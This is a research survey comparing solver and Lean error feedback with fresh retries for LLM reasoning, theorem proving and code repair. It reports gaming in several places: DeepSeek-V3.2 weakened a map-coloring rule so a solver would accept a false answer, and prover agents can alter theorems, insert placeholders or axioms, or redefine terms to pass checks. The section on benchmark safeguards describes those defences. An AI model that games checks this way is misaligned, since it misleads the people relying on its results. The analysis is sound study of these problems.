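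One condition returned only the solver's message, such as "clingo found no answer set (unsatisfiable)". The other returned a minimal core, found by the deletion method. Each allowed up to three repairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave false solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems with the bare message and to one with the core. When the model answered the problems directly, without a solver, it gave no false solutions, so the loop with the bare message had introduced the errors.

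For example, one map-coloring problem had four regions, each bordering all the others, and only three colors. No valid coloring exists, and the model's first program correctly had no solution. After the bare message, the model weakened the rule that neighbors must have different colors. The solver then found a coloring in which two neighbors matched, and the loop returned it as the answer. With the core, the model left the rule unchanged in each round and eventually reported correctly that the problem was impossible.

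The loop's design made the mistake more likely. The loop stopped early only when the solver found a solution, so on an impossible problem even a correct translation counted as a failure and triggered a repair request. No condition included feedback on whether the final answer was correct. The solver checked only the model's own program, and a separate program compared the results with the original problem afterwards.

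The experiment does not isolate the effect of the core. Besides listing the conflicting constraints, the core prompt told the model to leave them unchanged if the problem was genuinely impossible, which the bare message did not. In the map-coloring example, the core was only the rule about neighboring colors, so it can hardly have helped the model locate the conflict. Permission to report an impossible problem may have mattered more. Adding the same permission to the bare message would separate the two explanations, but the study did not test this, nor did it include fresh retries or placebo feedback.

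A core can also lead to a proper correction. In a staffing problem with six workers and five days, the core contained the staffing rule for the last day and the limits on each worker's shifts. The model identified its staffing rule as stricter than the original English, relaxed it, and obtained a valid roster after one repair. Relaxing a constraint was correct here, unlike in the map-coloring problem. The solver's message is not enough to tell the two cases apart, because the difference lies in the original text.

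With the stronger of the two models, Gemma 4 31B, the form of the message made almost no difference. Neither kind of feedback led to false solutions on the impossible problems. Over all 77 problems, the model got 65 right without repair, 68 with the bare messages and 69 with the cores. It got 76 right with chain-of-thought prompting and no solver. Most of the solver system's errors came from scheduling problems, where the model had trouble translating rules that involve counting.

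### Diagnosing steps in English reasoning

Solver feedback can also apply to reasoning that the model writes in English. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a solution into Prolog, a logic programming language, and tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the model receives the location of the faulty step, the type of error and evidence such as a counterexample or a missing premise. The model then revises its solution, for up to four rounds.

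The system has to translate the model's reasoning before checking it, so it may report a translation error as a reasoning error. To reduce this risk, it makes two separate translations and looks for disagreements between them. Translation errors occurred in 20.1% of cases before this audit and had almost disappeared by the third round.

The study tested four models, with between 1 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 240 problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It compared *SymDiag*'s feedback with four alternatives:

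- whether the final answer was correct
- a critique from another language model
- a numerical score from a reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers
- a score and error messages from a method called LogicReward, which uses the proof assistant Isabelle

*SymDiag* gave the highest final accuracy on every dataset. Telling the model only whether its final answer was correct improved accuracy very little. This favors the first view of feedback, especially since some questions were multiple choice and so easier to guess.

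*SymDiag*'s feedback came from a model with 120 billion parameters, which may have passed on knowledge that the smaller models lacked. The critiques partly control for this, because the same large model wrote them and they helped less. The LogicReward condition also included messages from a formal verifier, so a formal diagnostic alone does not explain *SymDiag*'s lead. Its advantage could come from locating the faulty step, from better translations, or from clearer wording. The study removed parts of the system one at a time, but it measured how well the system then detected faulty reasoning, not how well the reasoning was repaired. It did not include fresh retries or diagnostics from other problems.

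### Asking again without the core

Few studies appear to compare a solver's diagnostic with a simple request to try again. One that does is *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026). Its benchmark has 390 sets of premises, each with several related questions that ask whether a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or is undetermined. A solver checks whether all the model's answers can be true together and, if they can't, returns a core containing the answers that conflict.

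Without a solver, 52% of question sets had consistent answers, averaged over five models. Replacing contradictory answers with "unknown" raised this to 84%. Asking the model again without the core raised it to 88%, and adding the core raised it to 91%. Detecting contradictions and withdrawing answers accounted for 32 of the 39 points gained, asking again for 4, and the core for 3.

A model can be consistent without being correct, since it would never contradict itself if it answered "unknown" to everything. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed, so the models did not improve their scores in this way. Accuracy on individual questions rose less than consistency, from 77% to 78% with checking, 79% with another request and 81% with the core. The core therefore accounts for half of this small gain. Salla and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these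 differences, and a point or two could easily be noise.

The solver in this experiment detected conflicts among the answers, and no condition revealed whether an individual answer was correct. The repeated request also only approximates a fresh retry, because the models ran at temperature zero and the loop asked again only about answers that had caused a contradiction, at most twice each. Independently resampling the whole set of answers might have fixed errors that this procedure could not.

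The work on loop invariants also lacks a comparison between giving feedback and asking again. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* treats its average of 1.19 feedback rounds per repaired problem as a sign that its feedback is precise, but a fresh retry that succeeds also takes one round, so the low average alone doesn't show that the feedback helped.

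## The case for diagnostics in formal proof

A formal proof can run to hundreds of lines, and Lean rejects all of it if one lemma has the wrong name. A fresh retry discards everything the failed attempt got right. Lean's messages show where the proof failed and often what was left to prove there, so if diagnostics help anywhere, they should help here. Systems that use these messages have become far stronger than models that write each proof once, but most of them also changed several other things.

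### What Lean returns

As Lean runs a proof, it keeps a list of goals. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the facts available at that point. Each tactic closes a goal, changes it or fails, and many of Lean's error messages include the goal at the point of failure.

| Message | Usual cause | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown identifier | The proof cites a lemma under a name that does not exist | The wrong name, but not the right one |
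| Type mismatch | A lemma exists but proves something other than what the step needs | The statement supplied and the statement needed |
| Tactic failure | A command does not apply to the current goal | The command and the goal |
| Unsolved goals | The proof stops too early | Each remaining goal |

A program can also extract the goal at a step that the model has left unfinished with `sorry`. For example, to prove that n + 0 = n for every natural number n, the model can set up a proof by induction and write `sorry` for both cases. The open goals are then 0 + 0 = 0 and n + 1 + 0 = n + 1, and the model can work on each separately.

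Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, print the full record of one repair by Claude Opus 4.5. The theorem is about rings, which are number systems where ab and ba may differ. It states that if ab = −ba, then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b². On paper, (a + b)² expands to a² + ab + ba + b², and the middle terms cancel. The model's first proof introduced a helper fact, `hab`, which states that ab + ba = 0, and then tried to finish the first half like this:

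```lean
ring_nf                               -- meant to expand the square
rw [add_comm (a * b) (b * a), hab]    -- meant to replace the middle terms with 0
ring                                  -- meant to finish
```

Lean rejected the second line. The message said that the rewrite had failed because the goal did not contain ab + ba, and it showed the goal, which was still (a + b)² = a² + b². The square had not expanded. The message did not give the reason, which is that `ring_nf` is designed for systems where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The model worked this out and expanded the square by hand:

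```lean
rw [sq (a + b), sq a, sq b]       -- write each square as a product
rw [add_mul, mul_add, mul_add]    -- multiply out the brackets
rw [add_assoc, ← add_assoc (a * b), hab, zero_add]    -- cancel the middle terms
```

Lean accepted this proof, along with a similar one for (a − b)². The message clearly helped, but between the two attempts the system also had the model write notes on what had gone wrong, and those notes already named the lemmas for multiplying out brackets. A fresh retry might also have avoided `ring_nf`.

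### Repairing whole proofs

Provers use Lean's messages in two main ways. In whole-proof repair, the model writes a complete proof in each round of feedback. In step repair, a search program builds the proof one tactic at a time, and a model tries to fix a rejected tactic before the search moves on. Either way, a message is easier to use if the system attaches it to the tactic that caused it, as the one in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) does.

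In *Baldur*, an early whole-proof system, First, Rabe and colleagues (2023) trained one model to write proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle and another to repair them. To train the repair model, they paired each of the first model's failed proofs and its error message with a correct proof written by a person. With the same amount of computation, repair proved about 95 more of the 6,336 test theorems (1.5%) than additional first attempts did. They call the error message "crucial" to this gain. The result supports repair only for a model trained specifically to do it.

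Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained a single model to both write and correct proofs in Lean. With 32 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 88.1% of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark drawn mostly from school competitions. Allowing up to two corrections per attempt raised this to 90.4%. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, corrections raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

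An attempt with two corrections contains three proofs, so 32 attempts can produce up to 96 proofs. Without corrections, the model solved 89.8% of MiniF2F with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128. Most of correction's 2.3-point advantage therefore disappears when the methods are compared by number of proofs. Comparing them by tokens is more favorable to correction, because the limit was 30,000 tokens for a single proof and 40,000 for a proof with its corrections.

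A longer version of the loop gives better evidence. With up to five corrections per attempt and much more room for text, the model solved 92.7% of MiniF2F using at most 192 proofs per problem. Without corrections, it solved 91.0% with 256 proofs and 92.2% with 8,192. When Lin and colleagues removed the error messages from this longer loop but left the failed proofs in the prompt, performance fell significantly, which directly supports the view that the messages help with repair.

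However, the model's training included Lean's feedback in every proof-correction task, and these tasks made up half of the inputs in its reinforcement learning. Removing the messages therefore took away information and also gave the model a prompt format it had not been trained on. A mismatched diagnostic, like those Li and Li use, would have kept the format used in training.

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, focused entirely on training models to repair proofs. Public collections of Lean proofs rarely include failed attempts, so the researchers created failures from 39,492 correct proofs. They replaced a lemma or tactic with a similar one, or had a language model rewrite part of the proof, and kept the 260,125 versions that did not compile. Their dataset, APRIL, pairs each of these with Lean's error message, the goal at the point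 of failure and the correct proof. Training on it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt repair rate from 1.1% to 27.4%, compared with 26.8% for the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2.

This experiment compares a trained model with an untrained one, and both read the error message. Wang and colleagues tested whether learning to explain errors affected repair, but did not remove the messages. The gain therefore shows that models can learn to repair proofs, but not how much of that skill depends on the diagnostic. The task is also artificial, because each failed proof began as a correct one and is still mostly intact.

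They had also tried to collect natural repairs by giving one prover's failed proofs to the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, but it usually rewrote the proof from scratch. Some successes counted as repairs in a feedback loop may therefore be fresh attempts with a longer prompt.

### Refinement against single attempts

By 2026, general-purpose models could write Lean well enough to work in a loop without special training. Requena and colleagues built a deliberately simple system of this kind, AxProverBase, and added its parts one at a time to measure the effect of each. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, allowing up to 10,000 reasoning tokens per attempt.

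The experiments began with 50 independent single attempts at each problem. Extra attempts helped on the easier problems but hardly at all on the difficult ones. Twenty single attempts solved only about 5% of the problems in a comparison of four models, including Opus 4.5.

The next step was refinement, in which each prompt contained the previous attempt, its reasoning and Lean's feedback. This produced the largest gain of any component. The gain leveled off after many rounds, partly because the prompt included only the latest attempt and the model tended to repeat older mistakes.

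Memory gave the second-largest gain. One version showed the model up to five of its previous attempts instead of only the latest. The other had the model keep a short page of notes and update it after each failure. With the notes, the model proved 7% more theorems on average than with the history of attempts, at 20% lower cost and with half as much variation between runs. Tools for searching the web and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, added a smaller improvement.

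The types of error suggest why memory helped. With memory and search, failures from unknown names fell by 53% and failures from invalid syntax fell by 26%, while failures from unsolved goals hardly changed. A message that a lemma does not exist remains true for every later attempt, so a model that remembers it can avoid the same mistake even in a different proof. Part of a diagnostic's value may therefore come from facts about the software rather than the current proof.

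Models differed greatly in how well they used the loop. The Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Among Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts, 56% tried to load a library file that Lean could not find, compared with 0.4% for Opus 4.5. The Gemini models kept making this mistake even though the prompt specified the software version and the loop reported the errors.

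For the final test, Requena and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt and 50 rounds per problem. It solved 54.7% of the full PutnamBench, which by then had 672 problems. This was far from the record, since a commercial system called Aleph Prover had solved 668 by January 2026. But AxProverBase was simple and fairly cheap, averaging $12.60 per problem across the study's benchmarks.

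The large gain from refinement does not measure the effect of error messages alone. The prompt for single attempts required a complete proof with no placeholders. The prompt for the loop allowed unfinished proofs, and the system returned the open goal at each `sorry`. The model could therefore sketch an argument, see what remained and fill it in over several rounds. Each round also gave the model the previous attempt's reasoning to build on. No condition removed only the error messages from the loop.

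### Keeping the parts that pass

Building a proof in stages could help a great deal even if the model ignored every error message. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas, and the model proves each one correctly half the time, independently of the others. A single attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and at least one of five fresh attempts succeeds about 15% of the time. Suppose instead that the program keeps each lemma that passes and asks again only for the ones that failed. After five rounds, each lemma has passed with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, so all five have passed with probability (1 − 0.5⁵)⁵, or about 85%.

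The program in this example uses only a yes or no for each lemma, never an error message, a counterexample or a goal. The loop beats fresh attempts at the whole proof by a wide margin, but the gain comes from checking smaller pieces and keeping the ones that pass. A fair test of diagnostics would let the method without diagnostics keep its verified lemmas too.

Existing provers use verifier feedback in several forms. Lin and colleagues took an unsolved goal out of a failed proof, had the model prove it as a separate theorem, and put the result back. For the same amount of computation, this scored 1 to 2 percentage points higher on MiniF2F than regenerating whole proofs.

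In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to solve all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. On problem A5, the agent repeatedly got stuck on one lemma. It succeeded only after a second agent worked on the lemma separately, without the long history of the main proof. The researchers attribute this success to the shorter prompt, but they also gave the problem a budget of about $1,000 instead of the usual $50.

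For a longer project, the agent received a blueprint, a plan that lists the definitions and lemmas a theorem needs and how they depend on one another. When a lemma failed, Lean's feedback could reveal that the plan was wrong, for example because it left out an assumption or combined several steps into one. The agent could then use the diagnostics to change what it tried to prove next, as well as to repair failed proofs.

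Liu and colleagues also compared refinement with independent sampling on Putnam problem B4. Refinement produced a complete proof within five rounds, while independent sampling did not produce one in ten. But the feedback came from another language model, which judged proofs written in English before the agent translated them into Lean. Because the test covered only one problem, it is weak evidence even for that kind of feedback.

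### A loop against independent samples

*Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison on an equal budget. It studies mathematical constants whose exact values are unknown, such as Grothendieck's constant, which appears in computer science and quantum information. An existing proof shows that the constant lies below some number, but uses loose estimates for convenience. The paper's agent looks for tighter estimates and changes the Lean proof to match. An evaluator then checks the proof in Lean and verifies the numerical calculations separately.

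In November 2026 they published a comparison of several versions of the system, all using Claude Opus 5. In the basic feedback loop, the model proposed a change, a program returned the results from Lean and the evaluator, and the model tried again. A second version drew independent samples with no feedback and kept the best. The full system added separate roles for planning and writing, and let the agent run Lean itself. The other versions ran at least as long as the full system and produced at least as many tokens. The comparison used each version's best result within the full system's token budget.

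For Grothendieck's constant, the aim was to reduce an error term that started at 1. Independent samples reduced it 14-fold, the basic loop 250-fold and the full system 400,000-fold. For Korenblum's constant, the aim was to raise a lower bound from 0.35646. The basic loop raised it to 0.35648 and the full system to 0.35658, while none of the independent samples improved on the starting value.

The basic loop therefore beat independent samples on both constants, though with only one run per version. The samples all started from the same proof, while the loop could build on a version that the evaluator had accepted. Two successive 14-fold improvements would reduce the error term 196-fold, which is close to what the loop achieved, so keeping accepted progress could explain most of the gap without any help from error messages. A test of this would use a loop that starts each round from the best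 accepted proof but never shows the model why a change failed.

### Taking Lean away from the agent

The strongest agents of late 2026 run Lean whenever they choose, often many times during one proof. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026), also published in November, tested how much such agents depend on Lean. The benchmark has 341 tasks based on theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources, with a budget of $200 each. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 281.

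On the 230 tasks with a single missing proof, two other models also tried to write the answer in one response, without tools or feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6, compared with 163 as an agent with all its tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 3, compared with 148.

Arnal and colleagues then removed individual tools on a fixed set of 72 tasks. One tool was a scratchpad for running pieces of Lean code, and another compiled the whole submission and returned any errors.

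| Lean tools available | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Both (three runs) | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| Compiler only | 36 | 45 |
| Scratchpad only | 24 | 39 |
| Neither | 1 | 4 |

Without either tool, the agents could still read the textbook's proof, search the library and revise their work within the same budget, but more time to think did not make up for the loss of Lean. Luck can't explain the collapse, because each model had the same result in all three full runs on 69 of the 72 tasks.

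But removing both tools took away the acceptance signal as well as the diagnostics. The agent then had to submit its proof without knowing whether it passed, so both views of feedback predict a collapse. The study did not include a tool that returned only "accepted" or "rejected", which would distinguish the two views. Such a tool would also let the agent test its lemmas one at a time, which could matter a lot because 92.9% of GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions used lemmas it had added itself.

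Better diagnostics may also save money even when they don't reduce the number of mistakes. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes a system for proofs in cryptography that gives an agent a processed version of the verifier's proof state. On lemmas that the agent proved both with and without this help, it made errors at similar rates, but with the help it spent a much smaller share of its budget on steps that the verifier rejected.

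### Stopping a prover from changing the theorem

All these success rates are valid only if the prover proved the original theorem. A loop that stops as soon as something compiles gives the model many chances to make the task easier, much as DeepSeek-V3.2 did when it weakened the map-coloring rule described in the previous section. The agent in Liu and colleagues' system could even revise a statement it judged false. Such changes can be useful when the agent works with a mathematician, but they would invalidate a benchmark result.

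AxProverBase first runs a program that rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or introduces a new axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. A language model then compares the theorem with the original and checks for tricks the program may have missed. If it finds a problem, its comments go back into the loop as feedback. This second check is not sound, because a language model can overlook a change. Requena and colleagues suggest using stricter checking software.

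*AutoformBench* has stricter protection because its agents must write new definitions, which gives them more ways to cheat. An agent could keep the theorem's wording but make the claim trivial by using special Lean keywords to redefine one of its terms. The grading program therefore copies only the agent's answer files into a clean version of the task. It then runs Comparator, which Adamczewski and Bloom also use, and which can detect changes to the benchmark's definitions as well as to the theorem. Finally, Nanoda, a separate implementation of Lean's kernel, checks the proof again. The benchmark also runs on Lean 4.32.2, the release that fixed the July kernel bug.

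### Repairing one step during search

In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) ask whether a prover should fix a rejected step or use the time to try another candidate. Their search program takes the most promising goal, has a small model suggest several tactics for it, and runs each one in Lean. If a tactic works, any new goals join the queue. If it fails, a second model receives the goal, the failed tactic and Lean's error message, and suggests a replacement. The program gives up on a tactic after a fixed number of repair attempts.

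They tested the program on 1,990 theorems from LeanDojo, a benchmark of existing Lean proofs, with a limit of 600 seconds per theorem. These are some of the results:

| Candidates per goal | Repairs allowed per candidate | Theorems solved | Mean time per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 20.9% | 54.9 s |
| 3 | 1 | 23.8% | 83.9 s |
| 5 | 0 | 29.9% | 116.0 s |
| 5 | 1 | 33.5% | 191.6 s |
| 8 | 0 | 34.8% | 200.5 s |
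| 8 | 1 | 38.7% | 367.3 s |

With the same number of candidates, repair always helps. At five candidates, adding one repair solves 72 theorems that go unsolved without it and loses only 1, but it takes 65% longer. Extra candidates do slightly better than repair for almost the same running time. Eight candidates without repair solve 34.8% of the theorems in 200.5 seconds, while five with one repair solve 33.5% in 191.6 seconds.

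The results for three candidates are similar. With repair, three candidates solve 23.8% in 83.9 seconds, while a straight line between the results without repair at three and five candidates gives about 25% for the same time. Repair does better when the search has only one candidate per goal, raising the share solved from 7.1% to 9.0% and adding just 0.6 seconds. No test used more than eight candidates, so the results for eight candidates with repair can't be compared with a search without repair that took a similar time.

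Deng and colleagues reach a conclusion more favorable to repair. They argue that mean times are misleading because theorems that run to the time limit inflate them. They instead compare how many theorems each version solves within the same time limit, and the version with repair solves more at nearly every limit. However, both versions get the same number of candidates, and a search without repair can run out of candidates before its time is up.

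The published averages show that many failed searches ended before the 600-second limit. With eight candidates and no repair, the search failed on 65% of the theorems. If all of those searches had lasted 600 seconds, the mean time would have been at least 390 seconds. It was 200.5, so nearly half of the failed searches, or more, must have ended early. Trying ten or twelve candidates per goal could have used some of the remaining time. A fair test would choose the best number of candidates for each method at each time limit.

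Even a clear win for repair would not show that the error messages caused it. The repair model has 4 billion parameters, more than the model that suggests the tactics, and Wang and colleagues trained it on APRIL. It might have done just as well by suggesting new tactics from the goal alone. Deng and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test repair without the error messages.

They also tested the program on Lean Workbook, a set of competition-style problems, where two repairs per tactic raised the share solved from 21.4% to 42.9% on one group of 98 theorems and from 19.1% to 31.5% on another 89. But APRIL's training data include more than 9,000 theorems from Lean Workbook, and Deng and colleagues mention avoiding overlap only for LeanDojo. Some of this gain could come from the repair model having seen the same or similar problems.

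Most individual repairs failed. In the run with eight candidates and one repair, Lean rejected 89,634 tactics, and the repair model turned 6.2% of them into valid steps. It fixed 14.6% of the tactics that made no progress on the goal, but only 5.4% of those with unknown identifiers and 1.8% of those with type mismatches. Type mismatch messages are among the most detailed Lean produces, but the underlying mistake often requires a different approach to the proof.

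## The case that sound checking and more attempts do the work

Few of the studies in the previous two sections gave the model as many fresh attempts as it had with feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) did, and the model kept most of the gain with fresh attempts.

### Four puzzles and fifteen rounds

They tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on four kinds of problems, with 100 problems of each kind. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it colors the points of a network so that connected points have different colors. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with misleading names, so a plan contains actions such as "succumb object a".

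A program checked every answer. After a rejection, the model received all its earlier attempts and one of three kinds of feedback: a notice that the last answer was wrong, a description of its first error, or a list of all its errors. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, the model criticized its own answers, or the program resent the original prompt unchanged until an answer passed.

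| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-criticism | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Repair without a diagnostic | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Repair with the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Repair with every error | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
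| Majority vote over 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-criticism did worse than a single attempt on three of the four puzzles, mainly because the model rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings but only 24 of 155 correct plans for Blocksworld, the one puzzle where self-criticism helped.

With a sound verifier, repair always beat a single attempt. On three of the puzzles, more detail in the verifier's message changed the score by at most four points, usually downward. Differences that small could easily be chance with 100 problems.

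In Blocksworld, by contrast, the diagnostic improved repair, and repair beat fresh attempts. Reporting the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 15 fresh attempts reached 68% and 25 reached 72%. If repair with the first error and 15 fresh attempts were equally good, a 19-point gap would occur less than 1% of the time, no matter how many problems both methods solved. Blocksworld is therefore an exception to Stechly and colleagues' statement that the table shows very little difference between the levels of feedback.

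One likely reason is that a Blocksworld message includes the failed action and the condition it needed, which often suggests the missing move. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same kind of message refers to obscure conditions, and it did not help. In graph coloring, a message identifies two connected points of the same color, but recoloring one can create a new conflict.

Comparing the methods by number of attempts also ignores how much more text the model reads during repair. Each repair prompt contains the whole history, so the fifteenth includes fourteen earlier attempts and their messages. If an attempt and its message are together as long as the original prompt, the model reads the equivalent of 120 prompts over 15 rounds of repair, compared with 15 for the same number of fresh attempts. Even 25 fresh attempts would then require much less reading than 15 rounds of repair, and they scored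 higher on every puzzle except Blocksworld.

### Filtering a stream of guesses

In Stechly and colleagues' explanation, the model supplies guesses and the verifier filters them. The loop succeeds as long as those guesses vary enough to include a right answer. The model does not have to recognize that answer or understand why the others failed.

The majority vote shows how much the results depend on checking the answers. It used 15 answers per problem, as one of the fresh-attempt conditions did, but chose the most common answer instead of checking them. It scored within two points of a single attempt on every puzzle. On Game of 24, the verifier found a correct answer for 28% of the problems, while the vote chose one for 6%.

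An earlier version of the coloring experiment accidentally tested the effect of false feedback. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), by Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, the loop with self-criticism ended with a correct answer to only one problem in 100, although the model had produced a correct coloring at some point for 40 of the problems. In 39 of these cases, the model reported conflicts that did not exist, and the loop continued past the correct answer. A sound verifier that stopped the loop at the first correct coloring would therefore have scored 40%, about the same as the loops with accurate messages, so the accuracy of the criticism made no visible difference on this puzzle.

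That experiment also has a weakness in that it ran the two methods at different temperatures. The loops ran at temperature 0, so their answers varied mainly because the prompt kept growing, while the 15 independent answers used a temperature of 1. The loops might have done better or worse at temperature 1.

Filtering can also compete with a more elaborate search. Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes and rates partial solutions while a program decides which ones to extend, had solved 74% of the same Game of 24 problems. For about the same cost, Stechly and colleagues made 150 fresh attempts at each problem and solved 70%. The score was still rising, but 30 problems remained unsolved. If the model had a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail all 150 only about one time in twenty, so its success rate on most of the 30 was probably below 2%.

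### What LLM-Modulo keeps of critiques

The same research group's general proposal keeps the diagnostics, although these results might suggest removing them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a model proposes plans and outside critics test them. Sound critics guarantee that any plan the loop returns is correct, but whether it finds one depends on the range of candidates the model can produce.

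The critics' messages can range from "No, try again" to a list of everything wrong with the plan, and some critics can also suggest a replacement for part of it. A controller combines the messages into the next prompt, which it can also vary to draw out a different kind of candidate. The design therefore uses critiques to change what the model proposes, but the guarantee of correctness does not depend on them.

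The published gains do not show how much the critiques contribute. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues ran ten rounds of this loop on four scheduling tasks. On trip planning, GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 40% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 39.4% to 47%. They mainly compared the loop with a single attempt at temperature zero, so the gains combine the effect of the critiques with that of nine more attempts. GPT-4o's initial 3.4% was also lower than the 6.2% scored by the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Some of its early failures may have been formatting errors, which the loop checked for first.

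### Counting the cost of repair

Software researchers had already raised the problem of unequal budgets. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested whether repairing failed programs beat spending the same budget on new ones. They used Python tasks in which a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. When a program failed, the model read the error message, explained the fault and wrote a new version.

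"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" counted every program, including the repairs, so it compared 10 GPT-4 programs repaired once each with 20 independent programs. On APPS, a set of programming problems that range from introductory to competition level, repair's success rate was 1.05 times that of the independent programs. With 2 initial programs and 10 repairs of each, 22 in all, the ratio fell to 0.97. The best mix of initial programs and repairs gave GPT-4 an advantage of 8% on APPS, while GPT-3.5 gained only marginally.

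The same budget therefore gave better results when used for more first attempts and fewer repairs of each. This fits the filtering account, since first attempts differ from one another more than repairs of the same program do. The result is also consistent with repair helping, because a larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

Explanations use tokens too, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time counting all the tokens the model generated. The overall pattern was the same, though repair looked somewhat less useful when the model made its attempts one at a time, as it might in a chat with a programmer. This count is still biased toward repair because it leaves out the tokens the model has to read.

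When GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 explained the faults in GPT-3.5's programs on APPS, the success rate of each repair rose from 4.7% to 11.5%, and repair then beat generating independent programs at every budget. But GPT-4 is also better at programming, so its explanations may have passed on part of the solution. The comparison also treated GPT-4's explanations as if they cost no more than GPT-3.5's.

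Human explanations helped even GPT-4 repair its code. Sixteen participants, nearly all graduate students, explained the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had written. 33.3% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests when it used its own explanations, and 52.6% passed when it used the human ones. On competition problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in 7 of 80. Few participants included any code in their explanations, so the model was not simply copying a corrected program.

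The study supports both views of feedback. Much of the apparent gain from repair disappeared when repair and fresh attempts had equal budgets, but the content of the feedback strongly affected how well repair worked. A formal verifier's message is accurate, unlike many of GPT-4's explanations, but it usually shows where an answer failed and leaves the model to work out why. The human participants supplied that explanation. Their part of the study compared repairs only with other repairs, so it does not show whether human feedback beat fresh attempts.

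### Similar results with newer models

Several 2026 studies support this view, with some qualifications. *GraphInstruct* (2026) tests whether models can generate graphs that meet a list of constraints. With GPT-4o-mini and three rounds, the quality score was 0.749 for retries without verification. It rose to 0.795 when the verifier reported only pass or fail, 0.802 when it named the type of constraint that failed, and 0.810 when it gave the expected and observed values. The pass-or-fail signal accounts for three quarters of the total gain. The paper nevertheless concludes that the richness of the error signal is the main factor, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

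*AlgoVeri* (2026) is closer to formal proof. Models write classical algorithms in languages such as Dafny and Verus, and a verifier checks that each program meets its specification. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, *AlgoVeri* compares independent attempts with the same number of attempts arranged in chains of up to 15 repairs. Repair did not do significantly better at any chain length and often did worse. Gemini, a stronger model, kept improving as its chains grew longer, but longer chains also contain more attempts, so this does not show that its repairs beat fresh attempts.

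*When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) found that independent attempts far outperformed a verifier feedback loop at finding evidence that a Verus specification is incomplete. A single attempt succeeded in 26.4% of cases and three independent attempts in 59.0%, close to the 60.1% that the formula for repeated attempts predicts. A three-round loop with verifier feedback reached only 27.1%. The same loop reached 49.3% when uninformative text replaced the feedback, so the content of the feedback did harm. This task is unusual because feedback about correctness can lead the model to remove the evidence it is supposed to find. The result is therefore better evidence about feedback that is poorly matched to the task than about diagnostics in general.

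### When fresh attempts are a good bet

The filtering argument is stronger when fresh attempts succeed more often. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p and a repair takes three times as much compute. Repair is then worth using only if it succeeds with probability above 3p. If p is 40%, repair would have to succeed more than 120% of the time, so no diagnostic could make it worthwhile. If p is 1%, repair only has to succeed more than 3% of the time.

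The argument is therefore strongest on moderately difficult problems, which make up much of many benchmarks. It also requires attempts that really differ, since adding more does not help if they all rest on the same misconception. In Requena and colleagues' tests of AxProverBase, for example, extra single attempts hardly helped on the difficult problems.

A low p does not guarantee that repair will do better, though. Olausson and colleagues found that programs for harder problems also tend to be harder to repair. On introductory APPS problems, 13.7% of GPT-3.5's repairs passed, compared with 1.5% on competition problems. Even so, repair with GPT-3.5 had its largest advantage over independent programs, up to 34%, on the competition problems, because new programs so rarely passed there.

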